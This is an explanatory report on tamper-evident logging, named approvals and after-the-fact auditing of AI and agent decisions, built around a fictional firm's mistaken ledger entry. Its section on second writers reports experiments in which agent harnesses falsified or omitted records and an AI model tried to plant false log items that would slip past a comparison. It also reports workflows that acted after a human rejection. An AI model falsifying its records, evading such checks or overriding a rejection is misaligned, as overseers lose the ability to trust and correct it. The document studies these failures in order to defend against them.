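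To prove that B is in the log, Calder supplies B, the hash of A and the combined hash CD. The auditor hashes B, combines that hash with A's to get AB, combines AB with CD and compares the result with the root. This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't need to see the contents of A, C or D, so Calder could show a supplier the record of one bill without revealing anybody else's.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Calder, which produces 10,000 records a month, would take more than eight years to reach a million. A proof for one record among a single month's 10,000 would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

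A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having records added to the end. Suppose the auditors hold the root of the first four records, and Calder later sends them a new root for eight records and the combined hash of records five to eight. If the auditors combine that hash with the old root and get the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Logs of less convenient sizes need several hashes, but about 20 are enough for a million records.

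When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, many designs use the last one twice, so a log of A, B and C has the same root as a log of A, B, C and C. A firm could then appear to have recorded the same payment either once or twice. Beshane avoids this by including the number of records in the statement the system signs.

### From timestamps to website certificates

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to prove when somebody created a digital document, even if the timestamping service might cheat. Their method used hashes to link each certificate to earlier ones, so that the service could not insert a backdated document later. Their company, Surety, later published a hash every week in the *New York Times*, so rewriting its records without detection would have required altering newspapers in libraries across the country.

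In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a different danger, that an intruder might take over the computer that keeps the log. In their design, the computer replaces its secret key after each entry with a hash of the old key, then erases the old one. An intruder who finds the current key can't use it to work out earlier keys, so earlier entries stay protected. The intruder can still write false entries from then on, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system.

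In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a log on the assumption that its own operator might be dishonest. They proposed that auditors repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that particular records were still there and that records had only been added to the log. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a plain hash chain, but their tree-based version took 3 kilobytes.

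Certificate Transparency brought these ideas into everyday use. Web browsers use a file called a certificate to check which public key belongs to a site. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google published Certificate Transparency as a remedy in 2013. Its public logs, built as Merkle trees, list the certificates that companies issue, so a site's owner can search for any that nobody at the site requested. Google Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018.

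Public logs also help expose a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of history and shows them to different people. Calder could give its auditors one set of entries and a lender another, each with a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues created forks at ten positions in a log. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of them, because each version was consistent with itself. Once the original log's roots were public, the false version did not match them in any of the ten cases.

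### Approvals and software changes in one log

A perfect record of entry 48213 would show that posting model 4.2 drafted it, but not why Calder was using that version. Companies often keep such reasons in emails and tickets. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions about a model in the same hash chain as technical events such as training, testing and deployment.

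They define three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a new version. A waiver allows an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the tests are complete. Each includes the person responsible, the reasons, the systems covered, any conditions and references to the evidence.

At Calder, the log for the weeks before the mistake might read:

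| Date | Event | Person or system | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Test | Test software | Version 4.2 chooses the right account for 99% of sample bills; sample has no annual contracts |
| 24 February | Waiver | Finance systems manager | Allows use without a test on annual contracts until 31 March |
| 25 February | Approval | Finance systems manager | Authorises version 4.2 for all suppliers' bills |
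| 26 February | Deployment | Installation software | Version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 |
| 5 March | Approval | Helen Brandt | Entry 48213 |

An investigator who searched for version 4.2 would find the waiver within minutes, and Brandt's would no longer be the only name attached to the mistake. Because all five events share a chain, the manager could not add a waiver in April and backdate it to February without changing every later record.

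Firms can base rules on such a log. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of requiring a recorded approval before a high-risk system is deployed. Calder's vendor could also publish a signed reference to its own log, with a hash of the model version, and keep the underlying data private. If the two companies later disagreed about which version Calder had received, they could compare the hashes.

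Ojewale and colleagues have released a small Python library that writes both kinds of event to one file and lets compliance staff record an approval without touching the rest of the software. The library shows that such a log is easy to build. The evidence that it would speed up a real investigation is weaker, because they illustrate its use with invented cases at a bank and a health system.

### Saving the record before acting

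A computer usually holds new data in memory for a moment before saving it to disk. If Calder's system lost power after releasing a payment but before saving the approval to disk, the bank would have sent the money and lost the record of who approved it.

The system can prevent this by waiting until the record is safely on disk before it releases the payment. Beshane measured the cost of waiting, using a program that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. With four requests in progress at once on an Apple laptop chip, the results were:

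| When the program replies | Median wait | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | Under 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| After handing a signed record to the operating system | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| After saving the record to disk | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Saving each record to disk first makes each decision wait more than 100 times as long. The program also has to save records one at a time to keep them in order, so more simultaneous requests only lengthen the queue.

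None of this would be a problem for Calder, which could save a month's 10,000 records in about 41 seconds, but it would matter to a card network that handles thousands of payments a second. Such a network could save records in groups, as databases commonly do, or accept a small risk of losing the records of minor payments.

Beshane's receipts show whether the record had reached the disk. If Brandt keeps a receipt and the matching record later vanishes, she can prove that the record once existed. The program stops working if it fails to save a record, and after a restart it won't open a log with a gap in its numbering. Both rules halt work rather than let it continue with a record missing, which is sensible for payments but could be dangerous for uses such as a hospital's urgent drug orders.

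These figures come from one computer and a simple test policy, and the time to save to disk will differ on other hardware. They still deserve some trust, partly because Beshane built this version after admitting that an earlier system had not reproduced its published performance. Saving to disk doesn't protect a record from a fire or from an administrator who restores an old copy of the whole log.

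### The price of protection

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the time and storage that each layer of protection required. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. Adding structured fields, a hash chain, a Merkle tree and signed checkpoints raised this to 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one event in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the system had to prepare a checkpoint. Calder would need roughly 5 megabytes of storage a month, not counting the invoices.

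Depositing checkpoints costs more than creating them, and the price depends on where they go. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. For 100,000 events, with one checkpoint for every 100, they estimate a cost of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The estimates combine measured usage with assumed fees and currency prices, which fluctuate.

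At those rates, Calder would pay about 23 cents a month on the cheaper network with batches of 100. Calder's entries arrive about once a minute, so some would wait more than an hour and a half for a checkpoint. Batches of ten would cut the longest wait to about ten minutes and cost $2.30 a month.

Calder probably doesn't need a blockchain at all. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the alternatives by whom an outsider has to trust:

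| Where the checkpoint goes | What an outsider must trust | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the firm | The firm itself | None |
| A signed summary sent to the other party | The signing key | Negligible |
| A transparency log, like those for website certificates | The log's operator | Low |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Medium |

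The study concludes that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may suit two organisations that have agreed on one in advance. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust. Calder and its auditors already have a relationship, so a daily email containing the latest root would work nearly as well as a blockchain. The study did not test these alternatives against each other, and it used mostly simulated events.

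No kind of checkpoint preserves the records themselves. If Calder loses its log, the auditors' copy of the root proves only that the log existed. Somebody also has to compare the roots with the log regularly, or tampering will go unnoticed. Calder will probably spend far more on staff time for these comparisons and for issuing and replacing keys than on computing.

### Standards in progress

Published standards do not yet settle how an AI system should keep such a log. ISO/IEC 24970, from the two main international standards bodies, is the most general attempt. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as common capabilities and requirements, with a model of the information to record. According to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), national bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Zhao reports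 that the standard had reached final draft by the end of August.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to help companies meet the logging duties of the EU AI Act. The version released for public comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections on its contents page for storage, retention, log protection, privacy, and recording the people who review matches in remote biometric identification. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, so delays to one could affect the other.

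To save time, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the public consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and defers comments from the consultation to the next version. Zhao found prEN 18229-1 listed as "under approval" in late September 2026.

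A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act only after the European Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from early December, reports the first such reference, but it is for a quality management standard.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on how software agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Its September 2026 working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. That requirement would apply only to systems that claim to follow the specification, and it creates no legal duty.

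In the IETF draft, Zhao also explains that clicking "yes" in an agent's own window counts as authorisation only if it is linked to a permission from a separate authorisation server. However, the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as its recipient. A record could therefore meet the minimum by showing that Brandt approved "a payment", with no amount or account number. Zhao proposes that each approval cover the exact details of the action, as Brandt's signature on the hash of a proposal would.

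### Deleting personal data

A log that nobody can change conflicts with privacy law, which sometimes requires organisations to delete records. Under the GDPR, they should keep personal data no longer than necessary, and people can ask them to erase it. Organisations can refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires them to keep the record or they need it for a legal claim. An employer can therefore keep a rejected applicant's record while the applicant might still sue, but usually not forever. Deleting the record from a hash chain afterwards would look like tampering.

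The usual remedy is to keep personal data out of the log's hash chain. The employer stores the application in an ordinary database and puts only its hash in the permanent log. The employer can later delete the application without invalidating the chain, because the hash remains. The log still shows that a decision was made and when, but nobody can read what the applicant wrote.

Beshane warns that a hash can still reveal information that is easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the employer keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the application.

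Another remedy is to encrypt each record and destroy its key when the record must be deleted, which also makes any forgotten backup copies unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. However, their system generates these keys from a key shared by the whole batch. Deleting an event's key therefore doesn't make its record permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can regenerate it, and anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key. A firm that expects many deletion requests would do better to create an independent random key for each record.

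Destroying a key may not legally count as deleting the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it does, since that may depend on the country, how long the firm keeps the data and whether the remaining details could still identify somebody. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of April 2025 advised against storing personal data on a blockchain as a general rule. A Merkle root that covers thousands of records is much safer to publish than a separate hash for each person.

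The approver's name is personal data too, but deleting it early would defeat the purpose of a named approval. An organisation can put a code such as "approver 17" in the permanent log and keep the matching name in a separate, protected file. It can then identify the approver for as long as anyone might reasonably question the decision, and delete the name afterwards without breaking the chain.

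## What can a decision record prove?

Calder could hash, sign and timestamp every record and still have a false account of what happened. Those techniques protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. They do not ensure completeness, which means that the log contains every relevant event. An entry can also be false from the start. If the software wrongly records that Brandt's screen showed the service dates, a hash chain will preserve the false entry.

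Suppose Calder makes 500 payments in March and its software fails to log one of them. The other 499 records run in an unbroken sequence, every hash matches, and the latest checkpoint matches the auditors' copy, because the missing payment was never part of the chain. These checks would have shown evidence of a record being deleted later, but they can't detect that one was never written.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach it but can't ensure that they all do. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agents' logs on four levels (unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed), but even a signed log could omit half of what an agent did.

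Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events occurred and whether the record is complete. For the first test, they start from a ledger entry and look for the invoice or payment behind it. For the second, they start from a document outside the ledger, such as a supplier's statement, and look for the matching entry.

### Logs that nobody else can check

A software agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes the agent's requests to tools and returns the results. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that allows only additions, but the framework's own software wrote it, and the other 13 kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, quoting the file and line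 each time, and a model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks. Nobody repeated this part of the audit by hand.

Dai and colleagues then gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check.

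Logs can also lose events when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected the reply and prompted it to send only one, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model looked complete but lacked requests that the model had made.

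A careful reader might hope to notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. They repaired their method of making changes until a strong AI model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick the altered one more often than chance. Readers then judged one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
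|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records, whether or not they had been altered. The human readers were 20 volunteers, and stronger models have been released since, so these rates could improve. But if someone falsifies a record carefully enough, even the best reader can't tell it from a true one by its contents alone.

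The records still helped the three models identify the software fault that an agent had been working on. They named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs with the records, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But all three overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. If Calder asked a model to investigate entry 48213, it could probably trust the model more to find the mistake than to judge how well the log supported the explanation.

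### The second writer

A second writer is a system outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points no harness can avoid. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every program the agent started and file it changed.

They then compared the two logs. Items found only in the independent log were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were inventions or changes.

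In the strictest test, the rules for comparison were fixed before 84 new runs were made. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no inventions or changes in the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean records, but these omissions were real, because SWE-agent tends to drop requests.

The comparison's accuracy depends heavily on its rules. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions, mostly for a final tool result that never goes back to the model. A firm that starts comparing logs should expect to spend time explaining harmless differences.

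Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false items that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. The repeated sentences passed because the original rule required only that a matching event exist. Under a stricter rule, each event could match only one item, and the model failed in all 50 attempts. Calder needs the same rule when it matches payments, or one bank transfer of $12,000 could support two ledger entries.

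The point at which the second writer records events also matters. In a further 14 runs, the researchers altered test results before they reached either the model or the harness's record, so that any failed test appeared to have passed. The log of the model's traffic then contained the same false result. The log of programs showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it took the result directly from the test program. Similarly, if a supplier sends Calder a false invoice, every system that later handles the invoice will record the same false information.

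This arrangement relies on whoever operates the second writer. Dai and colleagues checked their own log against copies kept by the model's provider, and all 708 calls matched. Their tests covered programming tasks of up to seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to accounting.

### One claim about external emails

An auditor needs to know what the records are supposed to show before comparing them. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable by this definition because it specifies none of them.

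Zhao constructs an example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditable claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments.

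The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. The evidence supports the claim if it shows that these records captured every relevant email and that every one of those emails complied. It contradicts the claim if it establishes a single violation. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

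| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings do not show what the agent sent |
| An email that left four seconds after a person approved its permission; all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complied | The auditor must still match every other email |
| An email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window; the server's complete log has no permission for it | Claim contradicted | One violation is enough |
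| An email with no permission in any surviving record; the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable | The lost log may have contained a permission |
| Four emails in the gateway's log, but three in the agent's signed log | Extra email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

Somebody may have approved the email in the lost log, so treating the missing permission as a violation would be a mistake. But if a finding of "undecidable" has no consequences, a firm that knows it broke its policy is better off losing the evidence. Zhao advises auditors to report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

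The three logs also belong to different teams in the same firm. That separation is enough to check the agent and the people who run it, but a customer in a dispute with the firm itself would want at least one record from outside it.

### Why a firm's own log cannot establish full compliance

Zhao proves that some claims need a second writer. Suppose Calder claims that Brandt approved every payment in March before it left, and gives its auditors nothing but its own log. Two histories could have produced that log:

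1. Calder made two payments, Brandt approved both, and the software recorded both.
2. Calder made the same two payments and a third that nobody approved, and the software left out the third.

The auditors see the same log in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

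Signatures and checkpoints make no difference, because the software would sign the same two records and deposit the same checkpoint either way. A longer log does not help either, because it could still omit a payment.

The proof assumes that the software can omit a payment from the log. If engineers showed that the software cannot send a payment without recording it, they would rule out the second history, but their evidence would come from outside the log. The proof also concerns certainty, whereas auditors normally accept reasonable assurance. A signed log from a firm with little to hide may still make full compliance likely.

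A firm can disprove its own claim much more easily than it can prove it. If Calder's log contains a payment with no match in a complete list of approvals, the auditors need no other evidence to reject the claim.

### Approving the exact payment

In Zhao's example, the user did click to confirm the email that contradicted the claim. The click was weak evidence because it was recorded by the agent's own software, which was the system under examination. A bare confirmation also may not show which recipient and attachment the user agreed to.

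Suppose Brandt clicks "approve" on a $12,000 payment to a supplier's account ending in 4471, and the software sends the money to an account ending in 9020. If the log contains only "payment approved", it can't show which account she approved. If a separate system recorded her approval of $12,000 to the account ending in 4471, that record shows that her approval did not cover the payment the software sent.

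Two recent designs use cryptography to link an approval to a specific action. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an agent's request can carry a mark meaning that a person approved this specific action. The mark must come with the approver's own signature over a hash of the request, including the action. The approver can also sign a mandate in advance that lists what the agent may do alone and which actions need fresh approval. *Provable Authority* (2026) likewise requires approval of the exact hash of a transaction, and it also requires the approver to have authority over that transaction. If Brandt may approve up to $50,000, her signature on a $60,000 payment proves that she signed it, but not that she had the authority to approve it.

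However, people can't read a hash, so Brandt has to rely on what her screen shows. A faulty or hacked program could display the account ending in 4471 while giving her the hash for the one ending in 9020 to sign. Some banks deal with this by showing the amount and payee on a separate device before the customer confirms. Since 2019, EU rules have required the security code for most online payments to be specific to the amount and payee, and the payer must be able to see both.

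### Matching the ledger with the bank

For payments, Calder already has a second writer in its bank. An auditor would start with each payment in the ledger and look for it on the bank statement, then start with each payment on the statement and look for it in the ledger. A few lines for March might look like this:

| Calder's ledger | Bank statement | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to the account ending 4471 | $12,000 to the account ending 4471 | The payment happened as recorded |
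| $8,400 to a steel supplier | Nothing | A payment still on its way, or an invented one |
| Nothing | $6,150 to an unfamiliar account | A missing entry, and possibly a theft |
| $2,300 to the account ending 5186 | $2,300 to the account ending 9020 | The right amount went to the wrong account |

Checking only the ledger's payments would miss the $6,150. The comparison also has to include the recipient, because checking amounts alone would miss the last line.

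To test whether Brandt approved every payment, the auditor should take each payment on the bank's list and look for an earlier approval of the same amount and account. If Brandt approves payments in the bank's system, the bank holds the approvals as well as the payments. If she approves them in Calder's software, the auditor has to rely on Calder for the approvals, unless Brandt signs each one with a key that nobody else at Calder can use.

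The statement must also come directly from the bank. In December 2003, Bank of America announced that a document showing almost €4 billion in an account of the Italian dairy group Parmalat was not authentic, and the company collapsed within days. A bank is a second writer only for the accounts it holds, so its statement would not reveal a payment from an account that Calder had concealed elsewhere.

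Another limit is that the bank had no record to match entry 48213, which recorded a debt to the supplier before any money moved. When Calder pays the bill, the bank's records will confirm the amount and the recipient but, like the supplier's statement, will not show which accounts the cost belongs in. Some entries, such as an estimate of how much value a machine has lost during the year, have no matching record outside the firm.

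### What the approver understood

If every record matches, the auditor can conclude that somebody using Brandt's key approved a particular payment at a particular time. To conclude that it was Brandt, the auditor also needs to know who else could use the key. At the Post Office, Fujitsu staff could insert transactions that appeared to come from a subpostmaster's branch.

Even if Brandt certainly gave the approval, the record doesn't prove what she thought she was approving. Citibank had an accurate record of three people approving the Revlon payment, and all three misunderstood what the software would do. A written reason helps, but she could have copied it from the previous entry. A note that the invoice covers twelve months is better evidence, since she would probably have had to read the invoice to write it.

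In Zhao's example, the missing permission shows a breach of P-7, but it does not show that the user didn't mean to send the email or that the firm is liable to anyone. To decide legal responsibility, a court would also need to know what duties each person had and what they could reasonably have done. Some policies are also hard to test from records. The logs can show that an attachment went to the right person, but whether it "discloses no identifying information" depends on what the document means.

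### Review times and override rates

Logs don't directly record whether an approver paid attention, so organisations look for signs of it. The two easiest to collect are how long the approver spends on each decision and how often they overrule the software.

Review time is more useful for disproving a careful review than for proving one. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too little time to read a patient's file. But Brandt spent 31 seconds on entry 48213, long enough to open the invoice, and approved it without doing so. If Calder set a minimum of 30 seconds, she could meet it just by waiting.

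There is no standard time to aim for, either. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data protection authority, concludes that the right amount of time depends on the context. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. Calder could find out how long a reviewer needs by timing several accountants as they check the same invoices properly.

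*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also compares the override rate with the software's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrules software known to make errors is not reviewing it. This argument is reasonable over a long enough period. If 0.1% of entries are wrong, Brandt sees about one error every two working days. Even if she caught 60% of them and never rejected a correct entry, she would reject nothing on about three days in four.

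A plausible override rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is catching errors. If 1% of 10,000 entries are wrong and Brandt rejects 100 at random, her override rate will equal the error rate, but she will catch only about one of the 100 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. The Dutch draft treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. The final guidance of July 2025 still lists it as a measure to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

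Measuring overrides can also discourage them. The Dutch draft describes Polish employment offices where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check the changes and staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely corrected the algorithm, partly because of this monitoring. Calder could reduce this effect by reviewing a random sample of Brandt's approvals as well as her overrides, so that she could not avoid questions by agreeing with the software.

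Planting errors gives more direct evidence. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest mixing harmless but clearly wrong proposals into the queue and blocking them before they take effect. If Calder planted 30 wrong entries in a month and Brandt caught 18, her catch rate for errors of that kind would be about 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from 42% to 75%.

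Planted errors can also mislead. If they all involve absurd amounts, Brandt may learn to spot them while still missing annual contracts. If her manager punished her for each miss, she would have a reason to look for the planted errors. Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against punitive use. They also say research has yet to establish which patterns in an approval log show a careful review, and whether these tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work.

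A firm still has to decide how to treat approvals that may be automatic. Hsu and colleagues regard an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if people approve its actions as a formality. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly recommends that an organisation presume a system is operating on its own where staff rely heavily on its advice. For most of Calder's 10,000 entries, that would mean choosing safeguards as if Brandt's approval were not there.

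## When can a record and later checks replace approval?

If Calder has to choose its safeguards as though most of Brandt's approvals did not exist, it could consider removing those approvals. The software would post routine entries immediately, the decision record would show how each one came about, and someone would check a share of them afterwards.

Entry 48213 supports this. Brandt's approval did not stop the mistake. Calder found it through a budget comparison and corrected it from a stored invoice, and neither step depended on Brandt's signature. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. Rejecting one annual contract leaves the fault in place, but an investigator who finds one in the record can search for the others and ask the vendor to fix the cause. A record can also deter people. An employee has good reason not to redirect a payment if they know that any change to a supplier's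 bank details will appear under their name and that someone will look at it.

The main argument against removing approval is that a record alone doesn't prevent anything. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents that run computer systems, gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's backups. The data is gone by the time the log alerts an operator. Fear of being caught may deter a dishonest employee, but it won't stop a model from misreading an invoice.

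A record is also useless unless somebody reads it and can act on it. Fujitsu held data that might have cleared subpostmasters, but they had no way to obtain it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving overseers the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and roll back actions that are not yet final. A clerk at Calder who finds a run of wrong entries on a Friday evening needs at least the power to pause posting until Monday.

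Requiring approval doesn't always prevent unapproved actions either. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four publicly available workflows in the automation tool n8n carried out a protected action after a person had rejected it. In another test, seven of 300 paired approvals left work unfinished. A firm that keeps human approval therefore still needs a record of what the software did after each decision.

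### What an approver adds to a record

A record with later checks can serve some of the five purposes of a named approval. Checkers can catch errors if they look soon enough, and may catch more than an approver would. They can spend five minutes on each of a few entries and use documents that did not exist when the entries were posted, such as the supplier's next statement.

A full record can usually show the reasons for a decision too, and it can deter carelessness if it names the people who configure and update the software.

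A record and later checks cannot replace approval when the law requires a particular kind of person to make the decision. In California, only a clinician may decide that care is not medically necessary, so an insurer that lets software refuse a claim on that ground breaks the law even if a doctor checks every refusal the next morning. A record also cannot replace the person who hears complaints and can change a decision.

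### Ledger entries, payments and treatment

Where the law allows it, a firm can reasonably replace approval if it can reverse the errors, find them before they do serious harm, trace everything they affected and compensate anyone who lost out. Somebody must also remain answerable for the system. Three kinds of decision meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Moving a cost between accounts | Sending a payment | Refusing treatment |
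|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm reverse it? | Yes, with a new entry | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | It can reverse the refusal, but not the delay |
| Can it find the error in time? | Usually, before it publishes its accounts | Perhaps, within hours | Often not, because few patients appeal |
| Can it trace the effects? | Yes, through the ledger and reports | To the first account, but perhaps no further | To the patient, but not always to the effect on their health |
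| Can it compensate for them? | There is usually little to compensate | Yes, if it can afford the loss | For a bill, but not fully for lost health |

*Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, makes a similar distinction between a ledger and a payment. It saves a copy of the agent's environment before an action, so that people can restore it if the action proves harmful. This works for files on the firm's own computers, but there is no guarantee that it can undo effects elsewhere. The design therefore calls for human approval of irreversible external actions.

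Even errors in a ledger need to be caught by a deadline. If Calder checks March's entries in April, before it closes the quarter, it can easily correct entry 48213. Once it has published its accounts, a large enough error could force it to issue corrected ones, and its chief executive and chief financial officer would already have certified the originals.

The same system can also meet the conditions for one outcome and fail them for another. An insurer can probably rely on a later sample to find wrongly paid claims, but it should keep a clinician's review for refusals, as California and Arizona already require.

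If Calder stopped approving routine entries, it would still have to name one person who is responsible for the software. That person would need to see the results of the later checks and be able to withdraw a faulty version. Brandt could take this role, but only if she were given powers she lacks as an approver.

### What each caught error costs

A firm can estimate whether approval is worth keeping by working out what it pays for each error the approver catches. If a review costs r, a share e of the decisions are wrong and the approver catches a share c of the errors, the cost per caught error is

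r / (e × c)

Suppose a 30-second review costs Calder $0.50, 1% of entries are wrong, and Brandt catches 60% of the wrong ones. Reviewing 10,000 entries would cost $5,000 and catch 60 of the 100 errors, at about $83 per error caught. Approval is worth the money only if catching an error before it takes effect avoids more than $83 of harm.

This leaves out the correct entries that she rejects. If she rejects 2% of them, as in the earlier example, and a clerk with the same hourly cost spends five minutes on every rejected entry, each rejection adds $5. The table shows how quickly the price rises as the software improves.

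| Share of entries wrong | Cost per caught error | Cost including rejected entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83 | $105 |
| 0.1% | $833 | $1,005 |
| 0.01% | $8,333 | $10,005 |

The case for approval depends on the harm that later checks would not prevent. If correcting a wrong ledger entry later takes an hour and costs about $60, approving every routine entry costs more than it saves, even when 1% of them are wrong.

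A payment is different because Calder may never recover some of the money. If it typically loses 20% of a wrong payment, an error in a $12,000 payment costs $2,400 on average. Ignoring false rejections, a 30-second review is worth its cost for payments above about $417 if 1% of payments are wrong, and above about $4,170 if 0.1% are.

The calculation is least reliable when an insurer refuses treatment. Nobody can put an exact price on the harm from a delayed operation, and an insurer that counted only its own costs would leave out most of the harm. Cigna's estimated saving of about $135 per denial, for example, did not include what patients paid or went without. A firm should count outsiders' losses in full, but even then it may have no right to put a patient at serious risk to save money on reviews.

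### How many entries to check

Without approval, Calder would depend on later checks to show whether the software was working. If a share e of entries are wrong and an auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one wrong entry is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, an auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen entries if 1% are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. These figures assume that each pick is independent, so the same entry can be picked twice. An auditor who picks from a month's 10,000 entries without repeats needs fewer, about 2,600 if 0.1% are wrong.

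At five minutes each, checking 299 entries takes about 25 hours and checking 2,995 takes about 250. Brandt would need 83 hours to spend 30 seconds on every entry. Sampling can therefore reveal fairly quickly that a system makes many mistakes, but proving that it makes very few takes much longer. Calder could combine several months' results to confirm a low error rate, provided the software had not changed in between.

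Auditors also have to recognise the error. If 1% of entries are wrong and auditors miss 40% of the wrong entries they examine, they need to examine 498 entries for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error.

If a month had 100 wrong entries, a sample of 299 would contain about three of them, and the other 97 would stay in the ledger. The sample is meant to start an investigation that finds the remaining errors by their common cause. A sample from the first half of March would miss a fault that began with an update on 20 March, so Calder should take a new sample after every software change.

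### Rare and very large losses

Suppose one of Calder's 10,000 payments this month sends $2 million to a fraudster. A random sample of 299 payments has only a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 9,500 payments, and those checks would still happen after the money had left.

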